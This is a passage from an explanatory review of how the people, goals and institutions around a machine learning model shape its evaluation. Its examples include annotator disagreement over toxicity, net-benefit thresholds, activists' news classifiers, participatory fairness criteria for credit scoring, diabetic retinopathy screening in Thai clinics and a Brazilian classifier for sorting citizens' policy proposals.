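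Differences between demographic groups were less clear. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, while white raters did on two others. After the exclusions, each racial group had at most 25 people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) later reported an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for the safety ratings, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Knowing a rater's demographic group helped only slightly in predicting the rating.

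### Local and outside annotators

If outsiders get a community's standard wrong, an obvious remedy is to ask insiders. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They took machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women, and gave each post to three annotators from the group it was about and three from outside it. All 828 annotators lived in the United States.

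Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders were more likely overall to call a post toxic, particularly when it concerned women, LGBTQ+ people or Jewish people. But with posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. So a developer can't correct for outside annotators by simply making a model stricter or more lenient.

Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance, though, because each panel had only three members. If 70% of a population would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn from that population would reach opposite majorities about 34% of the time. The overall differences in ratings were statistically significant, so group membership does matter, but the 27.5% figure overstates its effect.

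Existing toxicity detectors averaged 63.6% accuracy against the insiders' labels. That is poor, because about 40% of the posts were toxic and labelling every post non-toxic would have scored around 60%. A model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on insiders' labels beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. But it was also trained on the same kind of machine-written posts used in the test, so the insiders' labels may not explain the whole difference.

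Local knowledge matters for the test questions as well as the answers. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate-speech tests for South-East Asian languages, asked Indonesian annotators to discuss test sentences they had flagged. Many of the unnatural ones were word-for-word translations from English, and some insults did not translate at all. The annotators, who came from two cities, also differed from each other. One usage seemed too formal to people in Jakarta but normal to people in Surabaya.

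*GENDIS* (2026) had annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria label YouTube comments about gender, 3,200 for each country. Three people judged each comment, and two had to agree on whether it was negative, positive or neutral. The researchers warn that such small panels can't fully represent their countries. Recruiting locally makes it more likely that annotators understand a comment, but the researchers still settled disagreements by majority vote.

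### How much do people in the same group agree?

One objection to speaking of what "the community" thinks is that its members may disagree with one another as much as with outsiders. The group's label would then be just another majority vote that silences a minority. There is substantial evidence for this objection.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed for friendly or proud use. They asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to annotate 100 posts for each of three slurs. Everyone judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. In interviews, annotators attributed their judgements to personal history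 and experience. Many posts also lacked clues about who was speaking or why.

Telling annotators to assume that a post's author belonged to the group only raised their agreement about whether to report the post from 0.15 to 0.18. The study is small, and the researchers recruited through professional networks in AI, so the figures can't represent these communities as a whole. They do show that people who belong to the same group and have similar professional backgrounds can still disagree about the right answer.

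Nationality does not reliably predict agreement either. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that, in data on hate speech from five countries, annotators from Singapore agreed less with one another than with annotators from the United States.

Dividing agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders gives a ratio that is 1 when people agree with their own group no more than with everyone else. For safety ratings of AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a ratio of 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole, but 1.12 for Latinx, 1.19 for white and 1.38 for Black raters of that generation. Narrower groups can thus have a recognisable point of view that a broad one lacks. Members of a group with a high ratio can still disagree a lot with each other. For example, if agreement with outsiders were 0.20, a ratio of 1.38 would mean agreement of only about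 0.28 inside the group.

The largest of these analyses suggests that comparing groups of annotators is too coarse a way to explain disagreement. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined more than 205,000 individual labels from four English datasets of harmful language. They modelled the annotators' backgrounds, the wording of the comments and the combinations of the two, while allowing for some annotators rating more harshly than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

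Ratings depended on the combination of an annotator's demographic group and a comment's content. In one dataset, hateful words raised the ratings given by older annotators more than those given by younger ones. In another, women may have rated slurs related to prostitution as more toxic than men did. A majority vote across all annotators could hide such a pattern, and so could averaging women's ratings across all kinds of comments.

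Maurer and colleagues also checked whether the patterns would recur with new people by splitting one dataset's annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds who had labelled the same comments. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. Some apparent group differences were accidental. In one dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to react unusually to slang and misspellings, but they had happened to receive more comments containing them and tended to rate those comments as not hateful. A model trained on that pattern would learn a quirk of how the researchers assigned comments.

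The objection therefore applies more to demographic groups than to forums. Nobody decides on behalf of all women whether a comment is sexist, but a subreddit has moderators whose decisions take effect. Those decisions can supply a *y* for the contextual risk formula even if some members dislike the decisions. However, moderators also disagree with each other. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of one popular subreddit where this happened on 29% of removed posts.

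Where a community has no settled answer, the formula can still work if *y* is the answer of a randomly chosen member, but risk then can't fall to zero. If a comment divides members 70 to 30, any decision is wrong for at least 30% of them, and someone has to choose whose view prevails. Jury learning, for example, lets the people running a system choose whose judgements it follows and in what proportions.

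Before making that choice, a forum can find out how divided it is. It could have several moderators label the same sample of comments and relabel some of them a few weeks later, then score a model separately on the comments the moderators agree on and those they don't. Maurer and colleagues suggest devoting more of the labelling effort to contested material, for instance by asking many women from different backgrounds about slurs aimed at women.

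## How do people's goals decide which errors matter?

Two moderators can agree on which comments break the rules but disagree about whether moderation software works well, because one worries about missing harmful comments and the other about deleting harmless ones. In the contextual risk formula, they share *P_c*, the distribution of inputs and correct answers, and differ only in loss_c, which measures how bad each error is.

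### Putting a price on a false alarm

Few people can say offhand how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Medical statisticians work it out by asking how likely a disease would have to be before a person would choose to act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the reasoning. Let *G* be the gain from treating someone who has the disease, *L* the loss from treating someone who doesn't, and *q* the chance that a patient has it. Treatment is worthwhile if

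$$qG > (1-q)L$$

Let *p* be the probability at which a person would just choose to act. At that point the two sides are equal, so

$$w = \frac{L}{G} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *w* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's *p* is 10%, which makes *w* one-ninth. The doctor therefore considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

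Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, uses this price to combine a model's successes and false alarms:

$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - w\,\frac{FP}{N}$$

*TP* is the number of real cases the model flags, *FP* is the number of false alarms and *N* is the total number of cases. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases per hundred with no false alarms. If a missed case counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of *w*, net benefit equals the share of real cases minus the contextual risk, so the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest risk.

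Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, 100 of which break its rules, and can choose between two models or use none.

| | Model A | Model B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking comments flagged | 90 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 180 | 20 | 0 | 900 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.80 |
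| Accuracy | 81% | 94% | 90% | 10% |

A moderator of an eating-disorder recovery forum who checks every flagged comment might be willing to read ten comments to catch one piece of dangerous advice, which means a *p* of 0.1. This moderator should choose model A. In general, moderators who review what a tool flags may accept quite modest accuracy from it.

On a political debate forum where the software deletes flagged comments automatically, a moderator might have a *p* of 0.5, because silencing a member seems as bad as leaving up a comment that breaks the rules. For this moderator, model B is better, and model A is worse than no model.

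Model A catches 30 more rule-breaking comments than model B but raises 160 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when *w* is below 30/160, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.16.

A model beats doing nothing whenever its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is higher than *p*. Model A has a precision of 33% and a recall, the share of real cases it flags, of 90%. Model B has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Which model is better depends on *p*.

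Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it always ranks models in the same order as net benefit at *p* = 0.5, as Flores and colleagues show. A developer who published only accuracy would steer the recovery forum towards the wrong model.

### When the price is uncertain

People rarely know their *p* exactly, and it differs from person to person. Vickers and Elkin's method therefore plots net benefit over a range of *p* values. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. They stop the plot at 20% because they think it unreasonable for anyone to require a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy.

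In an invented study, 10% of the men have aggressive cancer. A prediction model does better than performing a biopsy on everyone, unless *p*, the lowest cancer risk that would justify a biopsy, is below 2% or 3%. At a *p* of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing any cancers.

Researchers still disagree widely about what range of thresholds is reasonable for each decision. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, published in October 2026, uses a range of 5% to 30% for the probability of cancer at which a sample should go to an expert. Referring at 5% implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while referring at 30% implies that it is only 2.3 times as bad.

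Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's costs over only the values of *p* that people in the setting find plausible. They tested this on decisions about tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer. Different standards recommend the drug when a woman's risk exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had tuned to a 2% threshold.

Averaged over all thresholds, the tuned model did worst, scoring 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others, where lower is better. Averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it did best, scoring 0.0123 against 0.0153. This is one dataset, and the study didn't track what doctors did with the predictions, but it shows that a general-purpose score can rank the most suitable model last.

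If a model's predicted probabilities are right, each user can set the cut-off at their own *p*. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The model's AUROC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.

Using a model can itself be a burden, for example when it needs data from an invasive test. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtract one divided by that number from the model's net benefit. Someone who answers 50 would subtract 0.02. In the forum example, subtracting 0.02 for model A alone would lower its net benefit at *p* = 0.1 from 0.070 to 0.050, below model B's.

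### Activists who track killings

Government records of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, are often incomplete, so activists compile their own from news reports. To find cases, they read many articles about other violent deaths, which is slow and distressing. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), Suresh, Movva and colleagues worked with activist groups on classifiers that filter the news.

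Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues report in *News as Data for Activists* that 26 groups were using the project's email alerts. An Argentine group said the tool saved its members time and "the emotional burden". Another group, Women Count USA, had a search that matched about 15,000 stories a day in one news database, and the classifier passed on 0.94% of the stories it processed for that group. This low share shows how much reading the filter avoided, but not how many relevant stories it discarded.

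The activists also found it exhausting to read many reports of the same killing, so the system groups them together. A standard test would count each of those reports as a success, although a fifth report of the same killing may add to the activists' distress without alerting them to a new case.

The first version did not suit everyone. Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, describes a two-month pilot with seven groups in 2021. The English model had an accuracy of 84.8% in development, but the four groups that used it came to very different conclusions:

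| Group | What it monitors | Verdict on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Women Count USA | All feminicides in the US | Very relevant and useful |
| Black Femicide US | Killings of Black women | Useful, with about 4 in 10 articles relevant |
| Sovereign Bodies Institute | Missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people | Few relevant articles, and more reading than before |
| African American Policy Forum | Police violence against Black women | Few relevant articles |

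Most of this variation comes from which articles each group considers relevant and how often such articles appear, rather than from how bad they consider each kind of error. But Black Femicide US kept using a tool with a precision of about 40%. By the net-benefit rule, that makes sense for anyone whose *p* is below 40%, meaning they consider reading an irrelevant article less than two-thirds as bad as missing a case.

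That calculation compares the alerts with doing nothing, but activists already had their own ways of searching. An activist at the Sovereign Bodies Institute reported "spending more time than usual" on articles because of the alerts, so for that group the tool was worse than its existing routine even when it found something.

The team then built separate models for the last two groups. Because an activist can read only a limited number of articles, the team measured Precision@K, the share of relevant articles among the *K* that the model ranks highest. Flores and colleagues recommend this kind of measure when a fixed budget limits how many cases people can act on. Net benefit at a chosen *p* suits decisions that people can make one at a time.

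In tests on the team's own data, between 97% and 99% of the top 50 or 100 articles were relevant. In about two weeks of real use in December 2021, only 12 of 37 articles for the African American Policy Forum described Black women killed by police, and only 10 of 20 for the Sovereign Bodies Institute described a specific case. About a third of the articles in the test data were relevant, but relevant articles are rare in the daily news.

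The new models were still a clear improvement, since the old one had found almost nothing for either group. Suresh also reports that adding 30 difficult false alarms to one model's data lowered its test score but led to fewer new false alarms in use. The research team judged which results were relevant, and the activists' own longer trial was still under way.

Activists' goals can also change. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a later project with many of the same people, which explores whether AI tools could support more responsible reporting on gender-related violence. For that purpose, activists might want to find a badly written article about a killing already in the database.

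### When users want the false alarms

Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy organisation, tracks cases in which prosecutors charge people with crimes related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. The Counterdata Network, which grew out of the feminicide project, built the organisation a similar news classifier and deployed it in November 2024. *Beyond Accuracy*, a February 2026 case study from Data Culture Group, describes how the developers tried to improve the classifier.

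About 40% of the articles the classifier returned were irrelevant, which alarmed the developers. They first retrained it on articles that Pregnancy Justice's staff had labelled during their weekly reviews. The original training data lacked words common in real coverage, such as "midwives". According to the case study, retraining cut the false positive rate from 55% to 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the case study, which puts the original rate near 40% and the retrained model's at 12%.

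The developers then compared the retrained classifier, which relies on word counts, with larger models that represent the meaning of a text. They measured each model's false positive rate and running time, and estimated its carbon dioxide emissions.

| Model | False positive rate | Running time, relative to word counts | Estimated CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, retrained | 12% | 1× | under 1 mg |
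| Sentence-BERT | 9% | 18× | over 10 mg |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 7% | 31× | over 5 mg |
| MPNet | 7% | 105× | over 10 mg |
| mxbai-embed-large | 23% | 353× | over 100 mg |

The developers and Pregnancy Justice decided that the small gains did not justify the extra computing and emissions. However, the comparison leaves out how many relevant articles each model missed. The post also doesn't give the number of articles processed to produce the measured milligrams of emissions, so it's hard to estimate yearly emissions.

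The developers considered raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.8, which would reduce false positives but miss more relevant articles. When they explained this trade-off, Pregnancy Justice's staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policy debates and criminal cases helped them understand the wider situation.

For these users, *w* was close to zero for many false alarms, and it was negative for some because they benefited from reading the article. For activists who monitor killings, the same kind of error can be a serious burden. The developers had first tried to fix something that their users did not consider a fault. They could not have learned this from a weekly label of "relevant" or "not relevant", since staff marked an article as not relevant even when they were glad to have read it.

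### Criteria set by people without AI training

In these examples, the tool's users chose what to measure. A model's decisions can also affect people who never use it, such as loan applicants. They may care about who suffers from its errors, which average performance does not show.

In two studies led by Lin Luo at the University of Glasgow, people without AI training decided how to test a credit-rating model for fairness. Both studies used records of 1,000 loan applicants, each described by 20 features, such as age, job and whether the person had a telephone. The model rated people's credit as good or bad with 76% accuracy. Developers who use this dataset usually check only age and gender, which the law protects, and foreign-worker status.

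Luo, Nakao and colleagues analysed the choices of 26 people in *I think this is fair* (2026, first released in September 2025). Each person spent nearly two hours selecting and ranking about six features, choosing a fairness measure for each one and setting the most unfairness they would accept. Between them, they chose 19 of the 20 features, and 15 people included having a telephone, which many regarded as irrelevant to repaying a loan.

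The most popular fairness measure was counterfactual fairness, under which a person's rating must stay the same if only the feature in question changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most, which requires the model to approve different groups at the same rate. Twenty of the 26 people used different measures for different features. For instance, someone might want foreign workers to be treated equally as a group but want an individual's age to make no difference.

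Participants also set strict limits, typically accepting deviations of about 3% to 6% for the most common pairings of feature and measure, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. These percentages are not fully comparable, because a change in one person's rating differs from a gap between groups. Some of the limits would also be hard to check. If a model approved 70% of people in each of two groups, a test with 100 people per group would show a gap of more than 3.2 percentage points over half the time by chance.

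In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people turn their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check.

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Existing measure applied directly | 15 |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 |
| New measure of outcomes | 6 |
| Rule about how the model may use features | 18 |

Of the 15 criteria that applied an existing measure directly, 13 concerned features outside the usual protected ones. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to be as likely as other creditworthy people to receive a good rating. But these 13 came from only six people, so they're better evidence that such concerns exist than of how common they are.

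Three participants independently arrived at the false negative rate, which here is the share of creditworthy people whom the model rates as bad. A deserving applicant would fear this error most, while a lender might worry more about approving people who then fail to repay.

The participants in these studies had no loan at stake. The researchers did not tell them how the model would rate them, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them. This removes one source of bias, but it also means the studies can't show whether people would keep to their criteria if a stricter rule led to them being refused a loan or charged a higher interest rate.

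The choices also depended on what the researchers offered. Participants saw a list of 20 features from an old dataset and explanations of eight existing measures, and in the second study researchers helped them structure their ideas. Ten of the 26 people in the first study changed their priorities before the session ended. Both studies recruited partly through a university, and both samples were mostly young. The first study also excluded four people who thought a fair model should simply use the best evidence of whether someone can repay, a view many lenders presumably share.

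### Where a single price breaks down

Some harms are hard to compare on a single scale. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a missed case may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients can give a *p*, but men who agree on the value of survival may still disagree about life with the side effects, so an average *p* might suit few of them. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* considers models that distinguish more than two outcomes. These make the comparison harder because there are more kinds of error to weigh.

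Other objections can't be traded off against a model's errors. Ten of the 47 criteria in Luo and colleagues' study would ban certain features from a model's training. Someone who thinks a lender should never use gender is unlikely to change their mind because the model makes fewer mistakes with it. One way to respect such a view is to rule out models that use the banned features and compare the rest by net benefit.

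The person who sets *p* may also not be the one harmed by the errors. A moderator chooses how readily the software deletes comments, but the members lose their posts. A lender chooses the cut-off, but creditworthy applicants may be wrongly refused loans. The emissions that Pregnancy Justice considered affect people who have no connection with its work.

A lender could calculate net benefit once with its own *p* and again with one that applicants provide. If the same model has the highest net benefit both times, the disagreement about how much each error matters doesn't affect the choice. If not, someone has to decide how to combine the two sets of criteria or whose should take priority.

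## How do organisations and institutions decide whether a model is good enough?

A health ministry could agree on how serious each of a model's errors is and still find that the model doesn't help patients. Contextual risk covers only a model's outputs. An organisation also needs to know whether its staff can get an output at all, what they will do with it and who will be responsible for the result.

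### An eye test in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and patients may go blind if nobody catches it early. In 2020 Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

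In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview nurses.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary because they could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while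 the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible, since a guess could be wrong, but it also removes difficult cases from the accuracy figure. Suppose a system rejects the images of 20% of patients and is right about 90% of the others. Its published accuracy would be 90%, though only 72% of all patients would get a correct result.

An evaluator could add rejection to the contextual risk formula as another output with its own harm, but that harm depends on what the clinic does next. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede explains that the team changed the rule during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. The model and the photographs stayed the same, but Beede says the new procedure reduced unnecessary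 travel, missed work and anxiety, though she gives no figures.

Most of the nurses could tell when an image looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was, and they hoped to learn from the model's readings. Several also wanted to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A ministry that judged the system only by how many cases it found would not know whether it helped the nurses in either way.

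### Accuracy and care in later studies

A model that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy was accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for regional retina specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred only because their image was unreadable.

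Commenting on that study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected benefits to care "implied but unproven". They pointed out that even a correctly referred patient might find no specialist available.

Google's model has since screened hundreds of thousands of people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checked a sample of about 1% of patients from 45 sites. The model correctly identified 97% of severe cases and classed the rest as moderate, so they still got a referral. These figures exclude 596 of the 4,537 patients (13%) because they had no gradable photograph. Leaving such patients out is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had done so.

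A system can also reject too few photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) examined a different product at a public health centre in India. Human graders considered 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software accepted 46 of the 50. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Accepting more photographs saves patients a journey but may give them an unreliable result.

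A faster result can help patients even if it is no more accurate. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in Rwanda in which software flagged 275 of 827 patients for referral. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to hear immediately or to wait for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that was barely statistically significant. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports a larger effect among young people with diabetes. All those offered an AI eye test during a regular diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral.

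A rough calculation shows how much attendance matters. Let *d* be the share of sick patients that screening detects and *a* the share of those who then attend a clinic:

$$\text{share reaching care} = d \times a$$

About 34% of sick patients would reach care with the Thai specialists' detection rate of 84.8% and the lower Rwandan attendance rate. Using the model's detection rate raises this to 36%, while keeping the specialists' rate but using the higher attendance rate raises it to 44%. In this example, a ministry that compared only detection rates would overlook the larger gain, which comes from attendance. The figures are only an illustration, because they come from different countries and assume that sicker patients are no more likely to attend.

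Regulators have mostly looked at accuracy. In 2020, neither US clearance nor the European CE mark explicitly required evidence that an AI tool improved patients' health, according to MIT Technology Review. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* still warns that clearance doesn't guarantee a system is ready for use. Hospitals also can't assume that a widely used model has been properly checked, as Epic's sepsis model showed. Google has licensed its eye model to partners that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. The company says in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it is also working with Thailand's health ministry on the programme's cost-effectiveness.

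### Sorting citizens' proposals in Brazil

Eye specialists broadly agree on what diabetic retinopathy looks like, but institutions in some other fields have to decide what counts as a right answer while they build the model.

Brazil's government runs a website where citizens submit and vote on policy proposals. It has collected more than 60,000 proposals since 2023, too many for officials to read, so a publicly funded team built a model to sort them by theme. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from January 2025 to March 2026. It draws on 43 project artifacts, including notebooks, code changes, presentations and meeting notes, and on interviews with six people who had worked on or overseen the project.

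The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the artifacts. The team had stated only 38 of these (40%) in its task tracker or meeting notes.

| What the requirement or criterion concerned | Found | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities or limits it should respect | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output or delivery | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
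| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |

The most important unsettled requirement was the list of categories. The team began with topic modelling, a technique that groups similar texts without a fixed list. Later, the government body, the developers and the moderators passed around a draft dictionary of categories. When it seemed nearly finished, someone rejected it as "not at all what I want".

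The team eventually adapted a taxonomy that federal agencies already used, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government. People accepted it for different reasons. Managers knew its terms, it covered every agency, and the team could explain where the categories came from. The director of the government body that had requested the platform work thought it was merely the best one available at the time.

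In the contextual risk formula, the taxonomy supplied the correct answer, *y*. This let the team label proposals, train a classifier and calculate a score, but the score measured agreement with what the director called "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". One engineer said a proposal could belong to three or four categories, but the team allowed only two, so a classifier could match every label and still miss half of what someone was asking for.

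Nobody set a shared threshold for accepting the results. One interviewee wanted "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. Another said that the project's stakeholders learned little from F1 scores. When domain experts examined a sample, they thought the classification was "still very far off" but did not say how good it would have to be. Others considered whether the system was mature enough to launch without damaging the platform's credibility. Nobody tested whether the categories helped the officials meant to use them. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the classifier ever went live.

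The team also faced obstacles unrelated to the categories. It had developed the model on graphics processors, which the government's servers lacked, so it had to make the model run on ordinary processors. It also needed to write results to a database that it had no permission to change. The classifier had what Ferreira and colleagues call endorsement, which means approval of a project, but it lacked what they call sponsorship, which means continuing to give the project priority and remove obstacles.

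Ronivaldo Ferreira, the study's first author, had worked on the AI team as an engineer since January 2025. This gave the researchers unusual access, but it also meant that Ferreira interviewed colleagues and had taken part in decisions that the study analysed. The second author reviewed the coding of the interviews. Only one of the six interviewees came from the government side, and the researchers did not interview any citizens or ministry managers. The artifacts included no internal government documents, so officials may have written down criteria that the 40% figure omits.

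### Whose needs come first

Companies that sell AI systems also have to choose whose criteria to follow. Before ChatGPT appeared, Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied this with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies (*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, 2022). They asked the teams to plan a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a model's performance separately for different groups of people. Seven teams completed the planning workshops.

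One team was building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. Government auditors wanted it to be strict, while the companies did not want it to flag most of their clients. A team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the companies, who were its customers, and its manager explained that "the customer defines what is the best metric". The companies' clients, who would suffer most from a false alarm, had no part in the discussion.

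Teams also had more groups to consider than they could test. They discussed prioritising groups that might suffer the most serious harm, but few had any process for asking those groups about it. Participants also suggested starting with problems that were easy to fix, groups for which data already existed, or failures that might attract bad publicity. One participant noted that poor performance on British English would be quick to fix, but Madaio and colleagues point out that British English speakers are unlikely to be the people AI systems serve worst.

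Commercial plans influenced these choices too. Companies commonly ranked languages and countries in tiers by business opportunity, and some teams felt pressure to launch in new places before they had checked fairness there. Privacy rules made it hard to collect demographic data from customers, so several teams considered using their own employees' data. One participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

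These were planning discussions, so we can't tell from the study how the finished evaluations would have turned out. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most developers. Less interested teams might have given even less weight to people who weren't customers.

### From worries to a Context Brief

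Holmes and colleagues propose context specification to make such choices explicit. They divide it into inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, and illustrate it with their imagined railway.

The inputs describe the organisation and the tool. The railway has 1,000 employees and recruits under time pressure for a safety-critical job across 20 regions. Its ranking software comes with a chatbot that recruiters can ask about applicants. The evaluators would gather organisation charts, policies, purchase documents and the legal rules that apply.

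The activities turn this material into something an evaluator can measure. The team interviews recruiters, managers and senior leaders, and maps how hiring works. A language model can help summarise documents, but people usually have to explain the informal shortcuts and pressures. The team then groups their concerns into constructs and describes linking mechanisms, the steps through which the tool's behaviour could influence its users and lead to a real outcome.

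The main output is the Context Brief. Holmes and colleagues give a short sample:

| Part of the brief | Railway example |
|---|---|
| People | Recruiters, the hiring manager and an operations representative |
| Decisions | Recruiters accept, override or escalate rankings, and ask the chatbot about borderline applicants |
| Constraints | Many applications, little time and a growing habit of trusting the top names |
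| Linking mechanisms | Time pressure encourages over-reliance, chatbot summaries colour first impressions, and rankings may overlook the skills needed to handle disruption |
| Unknowns | How often recruiters override the rankings and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, and whether anyone records overrides |

The brief also separates questions that evaluators can answer on a computer from those that require watching people work, such as whether recruiters rely too heavily on the ranking. A record of overrides would be hard to interpret, because few overrides could mean either that the ranking is excellent or that recruiters don't check it. To test for over-reliance, the railway could have some recruiters assess applicants before seeing the ranking and compare their choices with those of recruiters who saw it first.

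Holmes and colleagues hope the railway will agree on what success and harm mean and use the brief to decide whether to run a pilot, launch more widely or withdraw. The brief does not set a passing score, so somebody still has to decide how much over-reliance is too much. Applicants appear in the wider list of stakeholders but not in the sample brief. A railway could therefore follow the method and still leave out the people its decisions affect, much as the fraud-detection team did.

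### Using a failure to find the wrong assumption

REAL, short for Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail, is a method for working out what to change after a test goes wrong. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, base it on a standard relation in software engineering:

$$D, S \models R$$

*D* stands for assumptions about the setting, *S* for the specification of what the system does, and *R* for the requirements, which are what stakeholders want to be true once the system is in use. The symbol ⊨ means that if the assumptions hold and the system does what *S* describes, the requirements will be met. A failure under realistic conditions shows that this claim is false, so at least one of the three needs to change.

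In the Thai clinics, *D* included the assumption that nurses could take clear photographs, and *R* might have been that patients get a correct answer the same day. Engineers could change *S* by training the model to handle dim images. They could also revise *D* by stating that the system is suitable only for well-lit clinics, or the ministry could relax *R* and accept that some patients must wait for a specialist to review their images.

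Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated REAL on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic brakes. They varied the pedestrians' size, clothing, distance and direction, as well as the weather. The detector consistently missed children, and fog made it worse. The researchers grouped the failures by cause and tried several remedies.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but some braking still came too late |
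| Retraining with 1,000 examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
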